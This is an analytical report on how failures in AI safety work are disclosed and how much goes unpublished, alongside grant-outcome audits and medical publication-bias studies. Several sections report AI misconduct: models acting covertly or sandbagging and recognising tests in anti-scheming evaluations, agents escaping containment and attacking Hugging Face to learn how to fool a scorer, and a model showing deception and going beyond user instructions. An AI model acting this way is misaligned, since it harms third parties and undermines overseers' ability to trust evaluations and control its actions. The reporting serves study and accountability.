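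Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found the commercial argument baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

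Part of this disagreement is about how the method affects a product, which researchers could test by tuning one copy of a base model on examples and another on human feedback, then seeing which users prefer. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Ngo says the larger model had already been tuned on examples, but OpenAI's summary calls it only GPT-3. If it was the untuned GPT-3, the result shows that tuning matters a lot but is little evidence about which kind works better. Ngo also cites an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Ngo says was not trained on human feedback and behaved erratically. That is one product, and it differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

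No experiment can show what other people would have done. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Schulman was already focused on reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would have built the same thing or something equally good without the earlier research. Ngo makes the good counterpoint that the person most likely to do the work instead, at each company, was usually another researcher motivated by safety who was making the same excuse. Even if each of them might have been right that refusing alone would change nothing, refusing together would have changed a great deal.

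Reasonable people can reach very different estimates, as some invented percentages applied to Habryka's $10 billion figure for ChatGPT's effect illustrate. Someone who credits RLHF with 80% of that effect, and thinks 80% of RLHF's contribution would not have happened without the safety researchers, would estimate $6.4 billion. Someone who thinks the shares are 10% and 20% would estimate $0.2 billion, which is 32 times smaller. The tuning experiment could narrow only the first share. Even if both people agreed on a total, they would still have to weigh it against whatever RLHF did for safety and whatever later slowdown the overhang argument predicts.

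The dispute is therefore likely to stay open, but future projects could avoid repeating it. Researchers who justify a method as a step towards supervising superhuman AI could say at the start what would make them stop. For example, they might stop if the method had improved commercial products for three years without helping anyone supervise a task that people cannot check. Ngo asks what someone who cared only about capability would do differently, and researchers can also answer that more honestly before anyone has made a lot of money from the work.

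### Training against covert behaviour

Safety training can improve results on a safety measure while making that measure less trustworthy. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to reason, before acting, about a written set of principles that forbade covert action and deception.

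The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training tasks. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. The training also made the models more likely to write in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at recognising tests.

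A simple calculation suggests how much test recognition might matter. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and otherwise does so at a fixed rate. If o3 recognised no tests before training, and training changed only its ability to recognise them, it would need to recognise about 97% of them afterwards to explain the whole fall in its rate of covert action. If it recognised half of them, the rate outside tests would be 0.8%, twice the measured figure but still far below the original 13%. On these assumptions, the training probably did make the model much less likely to act covertly outside tests. But researchers can count only the awareness that a model writes down, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

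That weakness is growing. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The difficulty extends beyond this study. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that although AI companies report results on various alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

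This case is included because OpenAI and Apollo could easily have left out the rise in test awareness, although the training did not miss its aim and nobody has shown that it made matters worse. A paper that reported only the fall from 13% to 0.4% would have made the training look more successful without containing a false number. Because they reported both changes, other developers know to measure test awareness before and after safety training, and to be suspicious of a large improvement when awareness has also risen.

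### Failures that outsiders helped bring to light

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The story came out in stages over almost six weeks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they made public |
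|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical account with evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | How the agents had worked together, and that the events leading up to the attack began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report on its internal investigation |
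| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page outside analysis |

OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence implicating its own agents. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July, which was fairly quick. But the attack was already public by then, so the episode does not show whether OpenAI would have announced it unprompted. The company later acknowledged that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

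OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Their analysis found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, although people had previously believed that one or two had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Journalists had reported in July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

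The correction matters for preventing similar incidents. A developer who believed the July version might have concentrated on hiding the answers, which would have done little about agents that already had them. Outsiders could establish the motive only because OpenAI let them read the agents' reasoning.

The disclosure still had gaps. OpenAI's report omitted the prompt that its researchers had given the agents, and the outside analysis covered only one week of events that had been building since May. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, says that METR described its methods but did not publish its own prompts or code, though she thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to have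 independent researchers conduct or review the investigations of the most serious ones.

The public learned much less about a second OpenAI failure that autumn. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which OpenAI confirmed the same day. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

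The safety tests arguably succeeded, since they stopped the model's release, but whatever training was meant to make the model honest and keep it within its instructions had failed. To avoid the same failure, other developers would need to know which methods OpenAI used, how the model scored, and what had changed since earlier models that passed. A verdict and a general description of the behaviour do not include these details. Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because detailed private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. According to Cotra, these documents seldom contain enough practical detail. Although many people heard about GPT-6.1 Astra, other developers may have learned less from its failure than from DeepMind's informal notes.

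### One researcher's list

*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) is a short notice on the blog Boris the Brave. Its author took a sabbatical to learn about AI safety, partly by doing independent projects in different areas. Some produced useful results, which the notice names. Others failed quickly, and the author moved on. The notice links to a longer account on LessWrong of the failed projects.

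No company had announced the projects and no journal editor was expecting a paper on them, so nobody would have noticed if the author had not reported them. A newcomer with a similar idea can now find out that someone has tried it, and perhaps ask what happened. The list also includes both the failures and the successes from the same six months, which even large organisations rarely do.

But the author wrote up only those failed projects that "still have something to say", so some were presumably left out. This selection is considerate to readers, and Lee's warning about floods of careless failure reports supports it. However, readers cannot calculate the author's failure rate from the list. Adding one line with the number of projects begun and abandoned would fix this without making anyone read about the uninteresting ones.

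### Who bore the cost

The people who disclosed most freely had relatively little to lose. The person who disclosed the failed projects risked only some personal embarrassment. DeepMind's team had to admit that it had put a lot of effort into a disappointing method. But no product depended on autoencoders, and candour about them may have improved the team's reputation. OpenAI and Apollo could report an awkward side effect alongside a large improvement.

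Disclosing the failure was harder in the other cases, and the people who faced the consequences did not choose the timing. Hugging Face had to tell its customers that an attacker had got into its systems, although it had not caused the failure. OpenAI then had to explain its part in the attack, which was already public. It also had to explain a cancelled product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the day a newspaper chose. In the dispute over RLHF, Ngo publicly accused former colleagues, which most people are reluctant to do because they fear criticism, and the accused had to defend decisions they had made years earlier.

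Some of the damage did not come from publicity. OpenAI would have lost the October launch even if nobody outside the company had heard what happened, and Hugging Face would still have had to repair its systems. Promising a company that it won't be embarrassed removes only the damage that comes from being seen to fail. It may do little for a company that mainly worries about competitors learning from its mistakes.

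This suggests that the failures most likely to stay hidden are damaging to admit and visible only to insiders. The cases fit that idea but cannot confirm it, because this section could only include failures that became known.

### Why published cases cannot reveal the hidden ones

Estimating the total number of failures from published cases requires knowing what share of failures people publish. Five published cases could come from ten failures if people publish half of them, or from 500 if they publish 1%. Reading the five cases more carefully does not reveal that share.

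Growth in the number of published cases also doesn't show whether AI safety work is failing more often. Most of the disclosures described here date from 2025 and 2026, which might mean that the work has been failing more often, that there is more of it, or that people have become more willing to disclose failures. If the number of failures doubled while the share published fell by half, the number of published cases would stay the same.

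Ecologists face a related problem when they estimate the size of an animal population they cannot fully observe. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method could estimate the number of failures by comparing two separately compiled lists. Suppose a list from blog posts contains 40 failures, a list from interviews contains 30, and 12 appear on both. The interview list then includes 30% of the failures on the blog list. If it also includes 30% of all failures, the total is about 100.

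This method works only if every failure has some chance of appearing on each list, and if appearing on one list does not make a failure more likely to appear on the other. Neither condition is likely to hold here. Suppose there were 200 failures, and confidentiality agreements kept 100 of them off both lists. The lists could still contain 40 and 30 failures with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100, half the true number.

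The five cases also cover only research methods, training and the containment of models. None is a failed grant, organisation or campaign for a law. To estimate how many such failures are missing, a researcher would need a list made before the results were known, such as a funder's record of the grants it awarded.

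## Counts of what AI safety papers and grants report

A few people have tried to sample AI safety work more systematically, starting from published papers, a fund's grants or a yearly survey of the field.

### Ten papers, one reader

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot for a study of how often alignment papers follow certain good practices. Navaie preregistered the full study, which is still in progress. It is designed to cover at least 30 papers, drawn at random from four research areas, with two people coding each.

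The pilot covered ten papers: four on RLHF, three on attacking models or testing their safety, two on interpretability, and one on robustness (keeping models reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile). Navaie coded all ten alone, marking each of five practices as present or absent.

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
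| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

An independent check could be a replication by another team, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the result. Although none of the ten papers cited one, the rate across the field could be above zero. If 20% of alignment papers cited such a check, there would be about an 11% chance that ten papers picked at random would cite none. The upper bound of 27.8% is the highest true rate compatible with finding none under this method. At that rate, the chance would fall to about 4%.

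When a sample of *n* papers contains no positive cases, the upper bound of this type of interval is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). The 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the number of standard errors used for 95% confidence. The upper bound is 27.8% for ten papers and would be 11.4% for thirty.

Navaie concludes that independent checks cannot be common, even allowing for some undercounting. The interval does not support the part about undercounting, because it accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled, not for checks that a coder overlooked. A paper also cannot cite a replication that another team carries out after it is published. The zero is therefore evidence that authors seldom get an outside check before they publish, but it provides little evidence about how often anyone checks their work later.

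Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, which Navaie describes as a deliberately low bar, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. Authors lose little by admitting that a method might fail in settings they did not try, but a record of failures must include the settings where they tried it and it failed.

The 40% figure for worst-case testing depends heavily on the mix of papers in the sample. All four papers on robustness or safety testing reported such tests, and none of the six on RLHF or interpretability did.

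### Eight papers that all scored zero for reporting failures

Navaie also audited eight hand-picked influential papers from the same four areas, including the InstructGPT paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Each paper received 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight principles from a code of research practice that Navaie proposes. One principle, full reporting, requires authors to report null results and failures alongside successes, disclose conflicts of interest and provide a way to correct errors. All eight papers scored zero on full reporting.

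These zeros are hard to interpret. Under the scoring rules for selective reporting, a paper that only notes some limitations should get one point. Nine of the ten pilot papers discussed limitations, so it would be surprising if none of these eight did. The audit gives one score for the whole principle, which also covers conflicts of interest and error correction, and its rules favour the lower score in doubtful cases. The zeros may be due as much to strict scoring as to authors leaving out failed experiments.

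A second person independently scored three of the eight papers, producing 24 pairs of scores, and the two coders agreed on 83% of them. Their weighted kappa was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalises a disagreement between 0 and 2 more heavily than one between neighbouring scores. Navaie treats this only as a sign that other people can use the scoring rules, which is reasonable because just three of the pairs concerned full reporting, and two coders can agree closely while applying a rule that measures the wrong thing.

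The paper's discussion also wrongly states that independent verification scored near zero in every area. The reported averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four areas. A score of 1 means strong internal checks but no outside check, so these averages are still compatible with the pilot's zero.

Even if every paper were scored perfectly, the counts would not show whether a paper that reports no null results had any to report, and they would leave out projects that produced no paper.

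### What became of 23 grants

A funder's list of grants avoids the second problem. The Long-Term Future Fund made mostly small grants, many of them for AI safety. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked up what had happened to grants the fund had made at least two years earlier, in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
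| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too obscure to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone. The aim was to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. Many grantees had little presence online, so a search that found nothing could mean that they had produced nothing or that they had not posted their work. Sempere followed up on some of these grants and found that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

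Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If all six obscure grants also succeeded, the share of grants would rise to 74%. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, lower than the table implies. The five excluded grants may explain the difference, since including them in the total lowers the shares to 39% of the grants and 33% of the money.

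The obscure grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with about $30,000 for the others. There were only six obscure grants, so the difference could easily be chance, but it still means that readers know least about where a good deal of the money went.

"Success" here usually means that the grantee produced what they had promised, so a grant could be rated successful without making AI any safer. Robert Miles, for example, received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value probably depended on whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or wider social change, which is hard to measure.

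### Why the individual verdicts stayed private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but published only two, along with the totals. This seemed less risky to him than the other options he lists in *Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2021), which were publishing everything, leaving out only the most embarrassing assessments, publishing only the positive ones, or publishing the totals alone. One of the published assessments was about Miles, a fairly public figure, and the other was about a grantee whose permission he had asked.

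His main concern was for people whose projects had produced nothing. They might already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could make them feel worse or lead others to treat them poorly. Most had probably taken a sensible risk that did not work out. The verdicts were also fairly speculative, and a mistaken one could do the person a lot of harm.

Sempere shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. Publicly, he described only broad patterns, such as that grantees with experience of the work they proposed had done better. In reply to a reader, he added that individuals had done better than organisations, and that the less successful research projects seemed to have had vaguer plans. Readers could not check his verdicts, and someone planning a project could not find out whether a similar one had failed. Sempere acknowledged that publishing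 the full version would have let readers correct his errors, which is important because his verdicts came from quick searches.

Both published verdicts were favourable, but at least six of the 23 grants had disappointed. A reader who saw only those verdicts would overestimate the success rate. The totals prevent this mistake, which is a good reason to publish them even when the details have to stay private.

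Sempere put the choice to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?* One reader argued that when a quick search finds nothing, it is responsible to conclude only that the outcome is unclear, since someone who won a grant to write a book and never published it might have fallen seriously ill. Another objected that people tend to post about their successes and not their failures, so silence is evidence of failure. The first reader agreed, but thought that a public verdict on a named person should be more cautious than a private belief.

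The objection makes a noticeable difference to Sempere's figures. If both disappointing categories count as failures, 65% of the 17 traceable grants succeeded. That would be a fair estimate for all 23 grants if successes and failures were equally likely to leave no trace. If failures were three times as likely to leave no trace, about four of the six obscure grants would have failed, and the overall success rate would be about 55%.

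Others on the forum worried that public verdicts would discourage people from applying for grants, especially for speculative projects. They suggested leaving out names, or letting grantees veto publication of everything except whether the verdict was positive. Leaving out names would not hide much, because readers could match the verdicts to the grant descriptions the fund had already published. The veto seems more promising. Asking all 23 grantees for permission would have taken more time, but some would probably have agreed, and the totals would still have included those who refused.

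Withholding the verdicts was defensible because so little evidence supported them. The case for withholding them is weaker when an evaluator has spoken to the grantee and seen their best results, since a damaging mistake is then much less likely.

### Later looks at grant outcomes

Three years later, *Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024) examined the public grants database of EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund. It focused on a $100,000 grant made in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. It also mentioned many other disappointing cases, but cases chosen for being disappointing cannot provide a failure rate.

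The person who had evaluated the game for the fund replied in the comments on *Review of Past Grants*, but only because an outsider had asked. The creator did not seem to have done much with the money. The evaluator called the grant bad in retrospect, which was unusually frank for a funder, but added that most early-stage ventures end this way.

According to the same discussion, grantees sent the fund progress reports every six months. The fund therefore had much better evidence about outcomes than Sempere could find by searching, but little of it was public. One commenter had found in 2022 that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing an assessment of the results. A fund manager said that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with how it turned out.

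The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. The 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds and a new AI fund*, explains why its managers are leaving and where the remaining money will go, but does not report how past grants turned out. Sempere's review of 23 grants still appears to be the only systematic public count of those outcomes.

### A graveyard with three entries

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) covers about 70 research agendas, meaning lines of work that share methods, aims or leading people. The team processed thousands of links, spent about two hours on each entry, and said it also tracked things that "didn't pan out".

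A list headed "Graveyard" contains three entries known to be inactive: a method called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, half of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, and a programme on the science of evaluations. Another list names eight organisations or agendas that were still active but, as far as the team knew, had no public technical safety output that year. One of the eight is a research programme at Conjecture, the company that anonymous critics had said lacked rigour.

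The review lists three inactive entries beside about 70 agendas, but this does not mean that only around 4% of AI safety research fails. The review does not give reasons for the three becoming inactive, and work can stop because it succeeded, lost its funding or merged with something else. Agendas can also continue after major disappointments. The review lists sparse autoencoders as active, although DeepMind had cut back its work on them that March.

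The 2025 review was the third edition, so comparing editions might reveal more agendas that disappeared. But the reviewers change their categories every year, so an agenda may disappear because they renamed it or split it in two. The review also relies on public information and mostly captures work that is easy to write up, so a project abandoned after a few bad weeks would probably never have been listed.

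### How to measure the missing results

No one appears to have published a measurement of publication bias in AI safety. Measuring it requires knowing both how each project turned out and whether anyone published the result. Navaie sampled only published papers. Sempere had a list of projects but judged most outcomes from what was public, so he could not tell how many failures had gone unpublished.

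A *cohort study* would follow a fixed group of projects from the start. Researchers would begin with every grant a funder made in some period, even those that later looked unpromising. They would then exclude grants that were never meant to produce a finding, such as a $40,680 university tuition grant that Zhang describes in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*. For each remaining project, someone who did not know the outcome would read the application and record what would count as success.

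Two or three years later, the researchers would use progress reports and interviews to learn what happened. A different person would search for a public account that a newcomer could find, because someone who has just read a paper presenting the project as a success may judge it more kindly. The interviewers should also promise not to share answers with the funder, since grantees who want another grant would otherwise have a reason to exaggerate.

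Lists of grants that researchers could trace already exist. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants, worth $12.16 million, between January 2022 and April 2023. Enough time has passed to trace these grants now, and doing so would be easier before the fund's managers move on. However, 52 grantees, roughly one in six, asked the fund not to publish reports about their grants. A study based on the public list would miss these grantees, who may publish more or less often than the rest, so researchers would need the fund's own records.

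A study could also start with new grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) names 11 recipients of more than $5 million. That is too few for a precise estimate, but they would make a useful trial. EA Funds, which describes its new Transformative AI Fund as "tolerant of failure", could ask every grantee at the start to agree to a follow-up, whatever the result.

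Suppose researchers followed 200 projects and learned the outcomes of 150, of which 90 succeeded and 60 failed. If they found public accounts of 72 successes and 18 failures, the publication rates would be 80% and 30%. Successes would be about 2.7 times as likely to be published as failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 4.0. But if the 50 untraced projects had all failed without a public account, the publication rate for failures would be only 16%, and the ratio would be 4.9. Persuading those 50 grantees to reply could therefore matter more than adding 50 projects to the study.

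Outside evaluation of grants seems affordable. A commenter on *Review of Past Grants* suggested spending about 2% of grant money on it, and guessed that for a fund giving away $1 million a year, one competent person could review three years of grants in four to six months for $60,000. For the 327 grants, 2% would be about $243,000.

A cohort of grants would still miss the internal research that AI companies fund themselves. A company could supply a similar list from its internal project approvals, but an outsider would have to see the whole list, including projects the company would prefer not to disclose.

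## Studies that measured publication bias by tracking whole sets of research

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have measured publication bias with cohort studies, which AI safety still lacks. Such a study starts from a list of research projects compiled before anyone knew the results, so researchers can count the failures that nobody published.

Other ways of measuring publication bias involve more guesswork. Some researchers look only at published studies and check whether the small ones report unusually large effects, which could mean small studies with disappointing results are missing. This depends on assumptions about what the missing studies were like. Others track down dissertations and conference papers, but they can't tell how many they have failed to find, and the unpublished work may be of lower quality. Even a complete list of studies can mislead if researchers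 check it too soon, because negative results come out more slowly. *Balancing the Positives and Negatives* gives the delay as 2.6 years for negative studies and two years for positive ones.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. The company files its methods and main outcome measure in advance, and later submits the results and the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyse. The company therefore cannot drop a disappointing trial from the application or quietly switch to a more favourable measure.

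In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used these files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, then contacted the companies, sending a certified letter with a deadline for reply if other attempts failed.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Unpublished |
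|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those appeared positive, or 94%. Unpublished trials account for only part of the difference. If all 51 published trials had been reported with accurate conclusions, 37 would have been positive, or 73%. The 11 misleading articles raised that share to 94%.

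Those 11 articles are examples of outcome switching. In each trial, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the measure the company had named in advance, and the article presented a different, favourable result as the main finding. Two articles reported the planned result less prominently, and nine left it out.

The journal articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's *effect size*, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect size of 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the increase came from leaving out unpublished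 trials and 0.04 from how the articles reported the published ones.

All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA's data, so publication bias had exaggerated a real benefit. But the exaggeration could lead researchers to make later trials too small. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Someone who planned for an effect of 0.41 when the true effect was 0.31 would recruit only about 57% of the patients required. A trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit would then have only about a 56% chance.

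The count of unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials at once.

### Four newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were reported accurately in journals. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, seven were reported accurately, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint article that pooled their data and reported a positive result. Pooling alone would not have made the result significant, but the article also departed from the planned method of handling dropouts.

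Journals accurately reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials of the newer drugs, against 11% for the older drugs. (The 2022 paper counts 4 of 37 for the older drugs, while the original paper counted 3 of 36, or 8%.) Journal readers would still have been misled, though less badly. If the two pooled trials count as positive, 17 of the 24 published trials (71%) looked successful, while 50% of all 30 trials actually were.

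The problem was also concentrated in two of the four drugs. For vilazodone, journals published two trials, both positive, while the FDA had records of seven, five of them negative. For the two drugs approved in 2013, journal articles reported every trial accurately.

The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and to about zero when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The near-zero figure is less reassuring than it seems because the FDA approves doses partly on the basis of successful trials, so counting only those doses excludes much of the data that a company would have had reason to hide.

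The size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison included only four newer drugs. After adjusting for whether a trial had succeeded, the odds of accurate publication were 6.6 times as high for the newer drugs as for the older ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 26.4). In the meantime, the rules on registering trials had changed and hidden antidepressant trials had drawn more public attention, including lawsuits, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

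### Survey experiments that nobody wrote up

The antidepressant studies show that results went unpublished, but Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit them or journals had rejected them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits could examine submission and journal review separately in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014). They followed experiments from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs researchers' experiments inside surveys of representative samples of adults. A typical experiment varies the wording of a question or shows people different images.

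The TESS archive listed 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. The researchers searched for papers reporting these studies and emailed the investigators on more than 100 studies for which they found none. They excluded seven studies that had appeared as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not determine. In the table, a strong result means the data supported all or most of a study's hypotheses, and a null result means the data supported few or none.

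| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |
| Total | 221 | 45 (20%) | 70 (32%) | 106 (48%) |

Studies with strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Nearly two-thirds of the studies with null results were never written up.

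Franco and colleagues classified each study by how its authors described the result. They could not check these descriptions against the original hypotheses because the proposals were not public, so a failed experiment presented as a success would count as a strong result. Authors had some freedom to do this. The researchers compared a set of published articles with their original questionnaires, which contained 8.7 outcome measures on average, and found that the articles reported an average of 5.5.

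### Authors as the main filter

Once a TESS study was written up, its result made little difference to whether it was published. Ten of the 17 null papers (59%) were published, compared with 56 of the 87 strong ones (64%). If authors had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had still published 59% of the null papers, about 27 null results would have been published instead of 10. Raising the publication rate for null papers to 64%, without any change in how often authors wrote them up, would have increased the number only to about 11.

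This probably makes journals look somewhat fairer than they were. Authors may have written up only the null results they thought had the best chance of publication. Also, 17 papers are too few to rule out a sizeable editorial bias, since the 95% confidence interval for the 59% runs from about 36% to 78%.

Expecting rejection can also deter researchers from writing up null results. Franco and colleagues classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who had not written up theirs. Fifteen had given up because they thought such a paper could not be published, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had moved on to other work.

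It is less clear whether this pessimism is justified. Franco and colleagues report that in medicine, studies of journal submissions and conference abstracts had consistently found little or no editorial bias against null results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, likewise attributes most non-publication to investigators and sponsors who do not submit, though it accepts that editors and reviewers can be biased. In clinical psychology, *Making Patient Data Count* notes that researchers think reviewers are harsher on null results, but that there are few data to test this. Journals do little to correct this impression. *Ending publication bias* cites an analysis of 215 neuroscience journals in which 180 did not explicitly welcome null studies and only 14 seemed to accept them without extra conditions.

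More recently, *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* followed 169 studies that researchers had registered on the Open Science Framework, a website where they can file their research plans. After at least four years, 104 (62%) were public. When asked about the others, researchers most often mentioned practical obstacles, such as a lack of time or a change of job. Null results were the second most common reason and rejection by reviewers the third. These reasons are self-reported, and practical obstacles could still affect null results more than others, because a busy researcher may find time to share a striking result.

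The largest recent survey also suggests that most of the loss happens before submission. Springer Nature, a scientific publisher, questioned 11,069 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025), in *The state of null results*, report that 68% of the respondents with null results had shared some in one way or another, often by talking to colleagues or presenting at a conference. The numbers fell sharply on the way to a journal:

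| Stage | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Asked about sharing their null results | 7,057 |
| Had submitted a paper based mostly on null results | 2,119 (30%) |
| Had their most recent such paper accepted | 1,228 (17%) |

About 4,900 of these researchers had not submitted such a paper or did not remember doing so, and 777 reported a rejection. The acceptance rate among those who submitted was 58%, almost the same as in the TESS cohort. But some had tried several journals before one accepted their paper, and the survey did not collect an acceptance rate for positive results to compare it with.

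These figures count researchers rather than studies, so a researcher who submitted one of ten null results counts as having submitted. The share of null studies that reach a journal is therefore probably lower than 30%. Springer Nature also recruited respondents through its own websites and mailing lists, and people who care about null results were probably more likely to answer, which would tend to make sharing look more common than it is.

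Among the 1,228 researchers whose papers had been accepted, 72% reported some benefit from publishing and 20% reported some harm or worry, usually about their reputation or career. One physicist had shown that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases, and had lost a grant as a result. Many null results embarrass only the people who publish them, but publishing this one also meant criticizing powerful colleagues, which people in AI safety say they avoid.

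### The nearest evidence from machine learning

No one seems to have tracked a comparable set of studies in machine learning. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues for publishing more failures, but the only measurement of publication bias it mentions is a 2015 pilot study of methods research in computing. It also notes that a journal created for negative results in machine learning and language processing has had little activity in recent years. This is what one would expect if negative results go unpublished mainly because researchers don't write them up, since having a journal that accepts them doesn't provide time to write or much reward for doing so.

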